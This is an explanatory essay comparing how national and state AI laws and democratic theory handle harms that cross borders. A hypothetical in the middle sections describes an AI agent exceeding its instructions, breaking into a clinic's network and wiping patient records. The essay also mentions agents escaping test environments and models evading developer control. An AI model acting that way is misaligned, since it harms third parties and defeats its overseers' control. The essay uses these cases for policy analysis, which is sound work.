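# Whether national AI governance can address harms that cross borders

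## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Artificial intelligence (AI) governance is the body of laws, standards and institutions through which governments and other organisations control how people build and use AI. Most of its binding rules are national or, in the European Union's case, regional. Legislatures pass them, regulators enforce them, and courts hear complaints under them. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that AI systems from one jurisdiction are frequently used in others, and that harm may occur outside the country where a company built or trained the system. Development is also concentrated. They cite figures showing that, in 2024, 64.5 per cent of "notable" models (such as those with leading test scores, very wide use or very high training costs) came from the United States and 24.2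 per cent from China.

A cross-border harm is an injury in one state caused by AI that someone developed, ran or directed from another. Critics of the present arrangement argue that national rules miss such harms because of whom governments answer to.

### The claim at its strongest

A government answers to the people who can vote it out or take it to court, and most of them live inside its borders. When it decides how much testing to demand of an AI company, it considers their safety and their jobs. It considers the safety of someone on another continent only if officials choose to. That person's own government has every reason to act but cannot regulate the company. So no one prevents the harm, and the injured person must then seek redress from a foreign company under foreign law, very likely without getting compensation.

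Tony Oweke makes this complaint in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* (2026). Before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, Oweke negotiated on AI at the United Nations for a bloc of 134 developing countries. Oweke describes AI systems spreading across borders "with no accountability to the populations they affect". In one example, cancer-detection algorithms trained on data from high-income countries misdiagnose patients across the Global South, because the data never represented darker skin tones and distinct disease profiles. In the other, European authorities use AI in border and asylum systems to assess credibility, verify identity and detect lies, and an opaque error could send someone back to persecution. Oweke attributes these harms to deploying the technology across borders without shared standards, and not to bad faith alone. The article gives no figures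 or named cases, so the examples illustrate the claim more than they support it.

Tran (2026) makes the fullest legal version of the claim in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, arguing that AI liability reform has stayed within national regimes while the harm crosses borders. In one of Tran's cases, an Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI, a US company, after its chatbot falsely tied him to a foreign bribery scandal, but the suit never went ahead. In another, which is hypothetical, a Southeast Asian firm builds a medical chatbot on a freely available American model, and the chatbot gives bad advice. The local firm's liability is fairly clear, but the American developer's is unsettled. Tran expects such harms to become more frequent and more severe, based on how AI supply chains work rather than on a count of incidents.

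In *From the AI Accountability Gap to a Global Accountability Infrastructure*, Venturini and Meira (2026), of the digital-rights group Derechos Digitales, point out that some technology companies have more resources than some of the countries they deal with, and can avoid a legal presence where it would be inconvenient. They argue that the communities most harmed by AI often have the least access to remedies or representation.

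These writers are concerned with people outside a state's territory. Their complaint would apply even if the state's AI statutes did not exclude foreigners by name and protected everyone within its borders, including tourists.

### What a rule can attach to

A state needs some link to the people or conduct it wants to regulate. For AI, four links matter.

A citizen-only framework, the narrowest kind, is a set of AI rules that protect, or give remedies to, only a state's own citizens or residents. A state may also regulate what its nationals do abroad, as Oxman explains in *Jurisdiction of States* (2007). A growing number of states also claim the right to try a foreigner who injures one of their nationals abroad, though they rarely use this right for common crimes.

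A territorial rule applies to conduct, products or effects inside a state's borders, whatever the nationality of those involved. Effects can include harm caused from abroad. Oxman writes that when an act in one state injures someone in another, most states accept that the place of injury may apply its own law to decide on compensation. States once largely limited their jurisdiction to what happened at home. The International Law Commission, in *Extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2014), lists multinational companies and the internet among the reasons they now extend it further.

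A market-access rule binds foreign firms because they sell or operate in the state's market. The EU's AI Act includes such a rule. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) quotes a recital that explains the Act's reach over foreign providers partly by the need to protect "natural persons located in the Union". That wording covers a Brazilian student in Lyon but not a French citizen in São Paulo.

Source regulation binds a developer where it builds its AI. It can protect people everywhere, since a model made safer at home is usually safer abroad too. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states are obliged to provide this protection, because their duty to protect life extends to people abroad who are threatened by AI development on their territory.

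National law could address both gaps in Oweke's examples. The asylum seeker is in Europe when the software assesses the claim, so an ordinary territorial rule could cover that person, although a citizen-only framework could not. The cancer patient's own government could refuse to let hospitals buy the tool until someone had tested it on local patients. The gaps are still real if these rules are missing or nobody enforces them.

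A state may be unable to enforce a law abroad even if the law covers conduct there. Oxman distinguishes the power to make rules, the power to judge breaches, and the power to impose consequences by force. Borders limit the third power most, since a state may not send its agents to arrest a person or seize property in another state without that state's consent.

### What an outsider may lack

"Unprotected" can mean that a person abroad lacks any of four things: protection, meaning rules that make the injury less likely; information about the system and its dangers; a remedy once the harm has happened; or a say in the decision that exposed them to it. A person can easily have one of these without the others. For example, a safety test in California may protect a patient in Nairobi who has never heard of it, could not sue under it and had no vote on it. Whether that patient is owed a vote is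 a question for political theory. The all-affected principle would give a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects.

Environmental law already separates these goods and offers some of them to foreigners. The Aarhus Convention of 1998, which the UK Treaty Series published as *Convention on Access to Information, Public Participation in Decision-Making* (2005), requires its parties to give the public environmental information, a part in decisions and access to justice "without discrimination as to citizenship, nationality or domicile". It also has a gap relevant to military AI. Parties may exempt national defence projects from the participation rules, case by case, and may withhold information whose release would harm defence or public security.

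### Outbound and inbound harm

Harm is outbound when a state's AI, public or private, injures foreigners, and inbound when foreign AI injures the state's own citizens. A citizen-only framework can fail to address either kind. The state can act against developers who cause outbound harm, but it has no motive to do so because the victims are not its concern. It does have a motive to prevent inbound harm, but may be unable to act against the foreign developers responsible.

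Every cross-border harm is outbound for one state and inbound for another. Effective action by either state protects the victim, so the claim holds only if both fail, which is a demanding condition. Because AI development is concentrated in the United States and China, good source regulation in those two countries would have covered nearly nine in ten of the notable models of 2024. But the same concentration also means that most governments face frontier AI almost entirely as an inbound problem and depend on what those two decide.

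### The three kinds of harm

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims or takes actions that its developer and user did not intend. It can arise because developers trained the system on a goal that only approximates what they wanted, or because the system learned a goal that fitted its training but goes wrong in other situations. Bengio and colleagues use a broader definition that can include conflict with the values of a whole society. The narrower definition excludes a system that does exactly what a harmful owner wants. A diagnostic tool that misreads scans because it had too little data is a borderline case, since its failure is one of accuracy more than of aims.

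Governments disagree about what counts as military AI. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that some restrict military functions to the battlefield while others include responses to natural disasters. *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), includes software that supports commanders' decisions, functions within weapons, and uses such as counter-piracy and border security. For cross-border harm, military AI differs from other categories because the state that would write the rules also uses the technology, and foreigners may be the intended targets.

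Malicious non-state use is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm by a person or group acting without state authority, such as a criminal gang or a terrorist group. These actors can choose to work from a country with weak policing. They can also choose their tools, including open-weight models, whose trained parameters the developer has published. Anyone can run or alter such a model, and the developer cannot take back the copies. Some groups work quietly for a government, which makes them hard to classify, but others still clearly fit the definition.

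### What "transnational governance" covers

Transnational governance means anything from shared technical standards to a treaty body with its own powers. Arrangements between these extremes include regulators exchanging incident reports and courts enforcing each other's judgments. Oweke's hopes for the United Nations cover much of this range, from brokering agreements between states on particular uses of AI to helping to spread enforceable legal instruments.

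The breadth of the term matters because it is much easier to show that national rules leave a gap than to show that a treaty body would fill it. Bengio and colleagues list the drawbacks of international coordination, including limits on sovereignty, less room for regulatory experiment and long negotiations between countries with different goals. Those with the most to gain from international coordination also do not necessarily want less national regulation. Tombe (2026), in *Priorities for Africa*, argues that Africa is more exposed to AI's harms and has little influence over how AI is governed, but still concludes that global governance alone is not enough and that regional and national responses have to be stronger.

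### A developer in A, a victim in D

A hypothetical case shows how the four bases work together. A company in country A trains an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on computers with little supervision, and runs it on servers in country B. A customer in country C tells the agent to chase unpaid invoices. The agent goes well beyond its instructions, breaks into the network of a clinic in country D and wipes the clinic's records. A patient there misses a treatment and is badly hurt.

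If A, B and C each protect only their own citizens, none of their rules helps the patient. D's rules would cover the patient, but D's police cannot enter an office in A to enforce them.

Territory gives D a much stronger basis for jurisdiction, because the injury happened there. The other three countries can point to conduct on their own soil. Oxman describes a similar case of fraud, in which a person in one country deceives residents of a second into sending money to a third, and says courts may hear it both where the offence began and where the offender carried it out. B's link is the weakest of the four, and perhaps nobody can prove it. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that cloud providers' current records show which region admitted and routed a request, which is not evidence of which hardware ran it.

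A country can use market access to regulate a company only if the company does business there. The company sells in C, so C can bind it, though C would write its rules with its own people in mind. If the company sells nothing in D, D has no market to close to it, even though the agent reached D over a network. If D is a large market for the company, the threat of exclusion may help the patient more than a court judgment that D cannot enforce.

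Only A can require the company to find out, before release, whether its agent breaks into other people's systems. Such a rule would protect the patient as well as people in A, unless it exempts exports or applies only to products sold in A.

| Rule | Protection | Information | Remedy | Say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's citizen-only framework | None | None | None | None |
| D's territorial rule | Weak, unless liability in D worries a company in A | Little that D can compel from abroad | A claim under D's law, hard to enforce in A | Yes, through D's own politics |
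| C's market-access rule | Incidental, if the company fixes the product for everyone | Whatever C publishes | Probably none | None |
| A's source regulation | Good, if the rule covers use abroad | Whatever A publishes | Only if A's courts hear foreign claimants | None |

No row covers everything the patient needs. Source regulation in A comes closest to protecting them, but it leaves them dependent on the goodwill of a government they cannot vote for. The patient is worse off if the company has published the agent's model as an open-weight download and the customer in C is an extortion gang with its own machines. B then has no role, C and D have no sale to regulate, and A could have acted only before the release.

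### What would count as evidence

Statutes would support the claim if they protect only citizens or people inside the country, or if they exempt exports or the armed forces. They would count against it if they bind a developer wherever its product ends up. But the text of a law can overstate or understate the protection people get, so the record of enforcement matters more. The claim would be supported by cases in which foreign AI injured people and the government with power over the developer did nothing, or in which victims sued abroad and recovered nothing. Cases in which a regulator acted for people outside its borders or a foreign claimant won would count against it. The claim would also weaken if companies apply one strict country's rules to everything they sell, since people elsewhere would then get the protection even though no one had legislated for them.

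A gap in national rules supports the case for an international body only if that body could get the relevant states to join and comply, and would work better than stricter regulation in the few countries where the developers are.

Bengio and colleagues report that systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI harms remains limited for most risks, and a person injured by a foreign system may never learn that AI was involved. A short list of known victims abroad is therefore weak evidence that there are few victims.

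## Whom national AI laws protect

The main AI laws of the European Union, South Korea, China, California, New York and Illinois apply based on where a company sells its system, where someone uses the output, or how powerful the model is. Their scope does not depend on nationality, as it would if governments had written them only for their own citizens.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has the most detailed scope clause, Article 2. It binds providers that place an AI system on the Union market, wherever they are based. A provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it under their own name. The clause also binds deployers, the organisations that use AI, if they are established or located in the Union. Providers and deployers in other countries are bound too when someone uses the system's output in the Union. A firm in Bangalore that ranks job applicants for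 an employer in Milan would come under the Act on this last ground, even if its software never leaves India.

The list ends with "affected persons that are located in the Union", which includes the asylum seeker in Oweke's example, but the Act may not help them much. Risse points out in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights* that the Act still permits uses of AI in migration control and law enforcement that carry serious human rights risks. Asylum decisions concern only foreigners, so lenient rules on using AI in those decisions affect only non-citizens, even though the scope clause treats everyone in the Union alike.

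People outside the EU also have limited rights under the EU AI Act. As adopted in 2024, Article 85 lets any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products, so someone in Nairobi could file a complaint. The complaint would not bring compensation, and the authority could find a breach only if the Act applied to the system. Article 86 gives affected persons a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk AI, but Article 2 limits that group to people in the Union.

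The Act's exemptions matter as much as its reach. It does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. If an army and a civilian police force use the same system, the Act still covers the police work. Two other exemptions cover research. The first is for systems and models that exist solely for scientific research and development, and the second is for all research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except tests in real-world conditions. The second could matter a great deal for misalignment, because an agent can break out of a developer's test environment and damage a foreign network before the company has released anything.

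The EU AI Act also exempts free and open-source systems, unless they are high-risk or fall under its bans or transparency rules. It places no duties on individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes, so if one of them uses it to harm a stranger, the case falls to criminal law.

### What European companies may sell abroad

The EU's AI Act defines "placing on the market" as first making a system available on the EU market, and "putting into service" as supplying it for first use, or for the provider's own use, in the EU. Its bans on the most harmful kinds of AI use the same terms. A German company could therefore build a social scoring system, which the Act bans in the EU, and sell it to a government elsewhere without breaching the Act. Export controls might still stop the sale.

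Legislators knew about this gap. Amnesty International's *Lawmakers reluctant to stop EU companies profiting from surveillance and abuse* criticised them for being reluctant to ban exports of AI that violates human rights. They had another chance to close it in July 2026, when they amended the AI Act to ban systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. For providers, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) limits that ban to placing such systems on the market or putting them into service. It adds that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical capability. A company that sold a "nudification" app only to customers outside the Union would seem to comply with the AI Act, though it might break its own country's criminal law.

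The EU AI Act restricts European companies more when they run a banned system themselves than when they sell it abroad. Its bans cover use as well as sale, and Article 2 applies the Act to any deployer established in the Union, regardless of where the people affected live. Read literally, the Act lets a firm in Paris sell a banned tool to a foreign police force but not operate the tool on the force's behalf.

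The same definitions apply to high-risk systems, which the Act allows but subjects to requirements such as data quality and human oversight. A diagnostic tool that a European company makes solely for hospitals in other regions would not have to meet these requirements. If the company also sells the tool in Europe, the tool has to meet them, and patients elsewhere may benefit too.

### South Korea and China

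South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that it applies to AI systems outside the country if they affect users or markets inside it. Foreign AI companies operating in South Korea must name a Korean representative to deal with the government, according to CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation of the law. This is a market-access rule much like the EU's. The defence exemption is also similar. It covers AI developed or used solely for national defence or security, as specified by presidential decree, according to a commentary from National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University in Taiwan.

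The Act's purpose clause refers to human rights and dignity without specifying whose. The Act attaches extra duties to "high-impact" AI, a category covering systems that could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights in fields such as medical devices, drinking water and loan assessment. Its definition of AI ethics does mention citizens, describing standards for a society that can protect "the rights and interests of citizens", in the Taiwanese commentary's translation. This is the closest any of these laws comes to citizen-only language, and it appears in a statement of ideals, not in the rule on scope.

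Some of the Korean duties could help people abroad. Operators of systems trained with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, a measure of total computation, may have to maintain a risk management plan throughout the system's life and report the results to the science ministry. A Korean developer that fixes a dangerous fault under such a plan has probably fixed it for its customers in Vietnam too.

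Remedies under South Korea's AI law are weak for everyone, including people in South Korea. APC (2025), a network of digital-rights groups, lists inadequate rights and remedies for affected people among the main criticisms of the law, along with low penalties and the absence of outright bans. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's (2026) English list of the current version's contents includes articles on official investigations and administrative fines, but none headed compensation or individual complaints. The law therefore gives no remedy to a person injured abroad by a Korean system, and it does not clearly give one to a person injured in Seoul.

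China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They expressly exclude companies and research bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. That public includes foreign residents as well as Chinese citizens, and users can complain to the authorities. But the measures don't cover a Chinese company that serves only customers overseas.

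That omission matters because China exports a good deal of AI. Risse writes that dozens of countries have received Chinese surveillance systems, which are designed to give governments the fullest possible view of their populations and have few rights protections built in. Risse is nearly as critical of the protections within China. The country's data protection law restrains companies but leaves the state's own access to data without meaningful independent oversight, and the rights it grants yield to "national security" and "social stability". A national law gives residents less protection when the likely source of harm is the government that wrote it.

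### Three American states, and harm with no location

By contrast, three American state laws regulate "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and Illinois followed with SB 315 on July 7. All three laws place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

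The three laws share what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls a virtually identical definition of catastrophic risk. SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things in that incident:

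- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack, or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition has no geographic limit, so sixty deaths in Jakarta would meet it just as sixty in Los Angeles would. The legislature's opening findings do mention benefits "for Californians and the California economy", but the definition has no similar language.

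This change is recent. In 2025, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* criticized existing rules for addressing issues such as consumer safety and privacy piecemeal, and noted that California's governor had vetoed an earlier bill on catastrophic harm in September 2024. A year after that veto, California had a law that lists loss of control as a danger and counts victims wherever they are.

A developer may need some link to the state to come under these laws. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". Even a foreign company whose model runs only partly in New York would have to plan for catastrophic harm everywhere. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before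 it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. SB 53 has no clause on location, so general legal principles determine how far it reaches. In practice it regulates AI at its source, because several leading developers are in California.

The three laws' requirements are modest. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and must follow it. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. Illinois goes furthest by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, but none of the laws sets a minimum level of safety. These requirements protect people abroad as much as Californians, but mostly against companies breaking their own commitments.

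The laws also cover the three kinds of cross-border harm unequally. Misalignment fits the definition best. Criminal use fits it poorly outside the weapons category, because the second category excludes cases with human oversight, which a gang supplies when it closely directs a model in an extortion campaign. Military use is mostly outside the definition. All three laws exclude risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". An analysis by the California State Assembly lists this exemption among the later amendments to SB 53. The Californian act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. New York and Illinois define a "person" to include only individuals and non-governmental organisations, so a government laboratory that trained its own frontier model would seem to fall outside both laws.

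### The clinic case under these laws

Suppose that the company in country A, whose agent wiped a clinic's records in country D, is a frontier developer in California. One injured patient is far short of the 50 needed for a "catastrophic risk" under SB 53. But the law also covers "critical safety incidents", which include loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury. This definition sets no minimum number of victims and does not specify where the harm must occur. If the agent's behaviour amounts to loss of control, the company must report it within 15 days of discovery. In New York and Illinois the deadline is 72 hours.

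The patient could also file a report, since all three states accept reports from any "member of the public" and do not require residence. Officials must review reports from developers, but they can choose whether to review those from the public.

After that, the patient would learn very little. All three states exempt incident reports from public records laws. California and Illinois list the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies as bodies to which officials may forward a report, but not D's government. New York lets its office share reports at its discretion with "other governmental entities", a phrase that could include a foreign regulator.

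The patient could not sue for a breach of these laws. In California, only the attorney general can seek the penalties, which reach $1 million per violation. New York's act states that it creates no private right of action, and the Illinois bill had the same provision when it was engrossed, before final passage. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law as signed. A victim in San Francisco or Chicago could not sue under these laws either. The laws leave existing rights and remedies intact, so the patient could still bring any claim that ordinary negligence or product liability law allows, and the published risk framework might be useful evidence.

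The EU's AI Act would offer less protection in this case, even if the same agent is on sale in Europe. The injury and the injured person were both outside the EU, and nobody in the EU used the system's output.

### What Congress could change

The United States has no general federal AI statute. Risse describes a patchwork of laws on subjects such as health privacy and credit reporting, with some enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency. Three proposals to regulate frontier AI were still before Congress in December 2026, so they did not yet protect anyone.

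A federal law could also remove protection for people abroad. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. If Congress displaced the state laws and counted only injuries inside the United States, people abroad would lose the coverage they now formally have, and Americans might not notice. Foreign governments therefore have as much reason to examine a federal bill's definition of harm as its penalties. State officials can also accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules in place of state rules if the federal rules are substantially equivalent or stricter.

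### How the laws compare

| Law | What brings a case within it | Whose injury counts | Main exemptions | Complaints and enforcement | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Sale or use in the Union, or output used there | People located in the Union | Exclusively military, defence or national security use; research before release | Anyone may complain to an authority; explanations only for people in the Union | Territorial and market-access |
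| China's generative AI measures | A service offered to the public in mainland China | Chiefly that public | Development or use without such a service | Users may complain to the authorities | Territorial and market-access |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Activity in South Korea, or abroad if it affects the Korean market or users | Chiefly people in South Korea | AI solely for defence or national security | Official investigations and fines | Territorial and market-access |
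| California's SB 53 | Training a frontier model; no location stated | Anyone, anywhere | Lawful federal activity; conflicting federal contracts | Anyone may report; only the attorney general may seek penalties | Source regulation in practice |
| New York's RAISE Act | A frontier model developed, deployed or operating in the state | Anyone, anywhere | Lawful federal activity; academic research at New York universities | Anyone may report; no private right to sue | Territorial trigger, worldwide harm |
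| Illinois's SB 315 | Training a frontier model; a filing duty for models in the state | Anyone, anywhere | Lawful federal activity | Anyone may report; only the attorney general enforces | Territorial trigger, worldwide harm |

None of the six frameworks protects only citizens. Three chiefly protect people inside a territory or market, and the other three count injuries anywhere in the world. The claim's premise is therefore wrong if it means that AI laws exclude people for being foreign, but partly right if it means that they exclude people who live elsewhere, as the European, Chinese and Korean laws largely do.

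How much that exclusion matters depends on where the developers are. As Risse observes, very little large-scale development happens in the EU, so Europe's lack of rules on exports is a bigger problem for surveillance tools and specialised products than for the most capable general models. The same gap in China's rules is more serious, because China has both the developers and the overseas customers. The American state laws can reach the relevant developers and define victims most broadly, but they require the least of companies.

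The five laws are most alike on armed force. The European and Korean acts exempt AI with a military purpose, and the American ones exempt the lawful acts of the federal government. None of the five would protect a foreigner whom a state deliberately injures with a weapon that works as intended.

### Reach on paper

Enforcement of these laws already lags behind their written scope. In the July 2026 amendments, EU legislators acknowledged that the technical standards companies need for high-risk systems were late, and that national authorities were late in setting up oversight bodies. Of the three American laws, only California's was in force in early December 2026. New York's and Illinois's take effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois does not require the published framework or the audit until 2028.

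Even when the California, New York and Illinois laws are all in force, the official record may not show whether they help anyone abroad. From January 2027 California must publish an anonymised, aggregated annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. New York's summaries begin in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. The three laws require an incident report to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description, and in some cases whether the company was using the model internally. None of them requires the report to state where the injured people were.

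## Who is owed protection and a say

California's SB 53 counts deaths in Jakarta, but nobody in Jakarta voted for the legislators who passed it or could stop them from repealing it. Whether that wrongs anyone depends on who is entitled to a say in the decision. A vote cannot settle this, because someone must first decide who may vote. The political theorist Frederick Whelan named this the boundary problem in 1983. *The boundary problem in democratic theory* (Song 2012) quotes his conclusion that it is "one matter of collective decision that cannot be decided democratically". *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* (Miller 2020) explains why letting a second group choose does not help: someone would then have to decide who belonged to that group, and so on without end.

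Arrhenius (2004) gives the example of Northern Ireland in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*. A referendum on its future could include voters there, voters across the United Kingdom, or voters in the Irish Republic as well. A Unionist and an Irish nationalist could both be committed democrats and still reject each other's choice of electorate.

Neither side of the argument about AI can rely on a fair vote to settle who has a say. National borders are mostly products of historical accident, so a legislature cannot claim that a fair vote excluded the people outside them, and supporters of a world body have no fair vote to cite for including everyone. Arrhenius proposes asking what democracy is for. Democrats need not vote on who should have influence, just as utilitarians do not vote on what well-being is. If democracy is valuable because it gives people influence over what shapes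 their lives, membership should depend on whose lives a decision shapes.

That idea supports the following argument against purely national AI rules:

1. People whose important interests a decision affects are entitled to a say in it.
2. Decisions about AI in a few countries affect the important interests of people elsewhere.
3. National lawmaking gives those people no say.
4. National lawmaking on AI is therefore illegitimate towards them, and they are owed a transnational body in which they do have a say.

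Whether AI decisions affect people abroad is an empirical question. Foreigners almost never have a formal say in those decisions, though they can lobby. Philosophers mostly disagree about whether foreigners are entitled to a say, and whether the lack of one calls for a new institution.

### Everyone affected

The argument that people are entitled to a say rests on the all-affected principle, which goes back to a maxim of Roman law, "what touches all must be approved by all". Robert Dahl, a theorist of democracy, revived the principle in 1970 and immediately saw how far it might extend. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) recounts his story of a Latin American friend who suggested, half seriously, that Latin Americans should vote in US elections.

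Robert Goodin's *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007) took the all-affected principle further. As Song explains, whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who the voters are, so defining the electorate as "everyone actually affected" is circular. Goodin's solution is to include everyone who might be affected by any possible outcome of any possible ballot, which is nearly everyone in the world. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* agrees that this is the only coherent reading, but argues that the principle then cannot draw boundaries, which was its original purpose.

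Goodin has since described what such a system might look like, in a chapter in Fung and Gray (2024), *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination*. Local matters would stay with local voters. A higher tier of government with limited powers would handle matters that affect or bind people across borders, and each of those people would have one vote for its representatives. Goodin adds that one vote each is fair only if the tier covers enough subjects for people's stakes to balance out, so that those with little at stake in one decision have more at stake in another. A body that dealt only with AI might not meet this condition, because the same people could have the most at stake every time.

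Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice*, narrows the principle to effects on self-determination and self-development, and gives people a stronger claim to inclusion the more a decision affects these. This excludes trivial effects but may not shrink the electorate much. Song points out that if people's say were proportional to how much a decision affects them, Latin Americans might deserve more say than many Americans over some US trade decisions.

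Critics reply that even a large stake in a decision does not always entitle someone to a say in it. Anna Stilz, in another chapter of Fung and Gray's collection, borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick: four men who propose to the same woman care deeply about her answer, but they don't get a vote. Harvard rejected 35,315 applicants in 2016, and Stilz thinks it owed them fair treatment but no part in setting its admissions policy. Miller makes the same point about job candidates, who are entitled to a fair hearing but not to a seat on the selection committee.

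### Everyone bound

The main rival is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to everyone bound by a rule. Its supporters start from personal autonomy. A government that can command people and punish them for disobeying may come to dominate them, and a vote offers some protection. Miller notes that "subjected" may mean either that the law binds a person or that the state can actually force that person to comply.

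Goodin argues that this principle, though it looks narrower, also reaches well beyond borders. States claim the right to prosecute foreigners who counterfeit their currency or plan terrorism anywhere in the world, so he thinks foreigners should have a vote on such laws. Miller disagrees, arguing that few people outside the United States know that American law could apply to them, and that such a remote threat does not shape their lives as their own country's law does. Miller would rather have states stop making such far-reaching laws and cooperate against cross-border crime.

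The all-subjected principle may also leave out too many people. Swedish law on maintaining nuclear plants does not bind the people of Copenhagen, who live just across the water from a Swedish plant, but Arrhenius thinks they could still justifiably want a say. *Enfranchising all subjected* (Goodin and Arrhenius, 2024) concludes that the all-subjected principle works best as part of the all-affected principle, which must supplement it in any case.

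### One release, two electorates

Suppose a company in country A wants to release a powerful open-weight model, and A's legislature must decide whether to permit it. A gang in country D could use the model to attack hospitals, while a programmer there could use it to build something valuable that no local firm can afford to develop.

| Person | Affected, on Goodin's 2007 reading | Affected, on Warren's reading | Subjected to A's law |
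|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer at the company, living in A | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Foreign student living in A | Yes | If a vital interest is at stake | Yes |
| Citizen of A who has settled abroad | Yes | If a vital interest is at stake | Mostly not |
| Patient in D whose hospital the gang could attack | Yes | Yes | No |
| Programmer in D who wants to run the model | Yes | Perhaps | Only if A bans the release and applies the ban abroad |

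The all-subjected principle would add the foreign student to A's electorate and might remove the citizen who has left. It would not give the patient a say, because a law that permits a release requires nothing of anyone in D. If A bans the release and threatens to punish foreigners who run leaked copies, the programmer gains a claim to a say. Oddly, nobody in D has one if A allows the release, even though that is the choice that could endanger the patient.

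Warren's reading includes the patient, but it is hard to apply because nobody knows in advance which hospitals the gang will attack. The claim therefore belongs to everyone who depends on a poorly defended hospital, and most countries have some.

Existing practice gives the decision to A's voters alone. Arrhenius imagines a US referendum on whether to hold a nuclear test in Nevada, where the fallout would hit Americans, or near the Mexican border, where the wind would carry it to Mexicans. Most Americans vote for the border. If only a state's residents should count, the decision is democratically impeccable. The example shows that something is wrong with that view, but not what the remedy should be. One option is to give Mexicans a vote, and another is to forbid the test.

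### Legitimacy in global AI governance

Eva Erman and Markus Furendal, political scientists at Stockholm University, have done the most to apply these ideas to AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2024), they object that people discussing AI governance usually consider only whether it produces good results. They argue that legitimacy also requires at least a "democratic minimum" in how people make the rules, and that much existing global AI governance lacks properties it needs to be legitimate. On this view, an expert panel that wrote excellent safety rules for the whole world would still lack legitimacy if nobody had authorised it.

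Erman and Furendal (2026) organise the problem around three questions in *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy*.

*The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that because AI affects everyone, both its development and its deployment should arguably be under democratic control. This is broader than most regulation, which begins when a product goes on sale. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023), which shares authors with the 2025 paper, gives a reason besides cross-border harm for making control partly global: the firms that build AI work in several jurisdictions at once.

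The people AI affects should be able to influence its regulation. Erman and Furendal warn that control by a few powerful states and corporations could worsen inequality and entrench global hierarchies.

**How should it come about?** They favour binding law over voluntary principles, and develop the idea of a "chain of legitimacy" through which authority can pass. An earlier article, *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, illustrates such a chain with the EU. Citizens elect the European Parliament directly, while their governments appoint the members of the European Commission, so the Commission gets its authority from citizens indirectly.

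Technology companies have no place in this chain. Erman and Furendal distinguish "democratic agents", which others have authorised to decide on their behalf, from "agents of democracy", which only strengthen values such as openness and accountability. Companies have epistemic authority, because governments rely on their expertise, and market authority, because of their economic weight. Neither entitles them to decide for other people, even if they pass on the public's concerns faithfully. By contrast, the Geneva Conventions give the International Committee of the Red Cross a mandate to monitor humanitarian law. Erman and Furendal think that groups with moral authority, and possibly those with expertise, could one day receive similar mandates for AI, but they see little prospect of companies receiving them.

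They also observe that when companies speak of "democratising" AI, they often mean making it more accessible. An open-weight release does this very well, since it gives the programmer in D a model, but the patient still has no influence over the company's decision to publish it.

The argument about companies is convincing even to someone who rejects the all-affected principle, because it relies only on the fact that nobody authorised the companies. The wider argument is more vulnerable because it assumes that being affected by AI gives people a claim to help govern it, which Stilz and Miller deny. The chain of authorisation also runs through governments, and not all of them are elected. In a global body that included China, that chain would be weak at a very important point.

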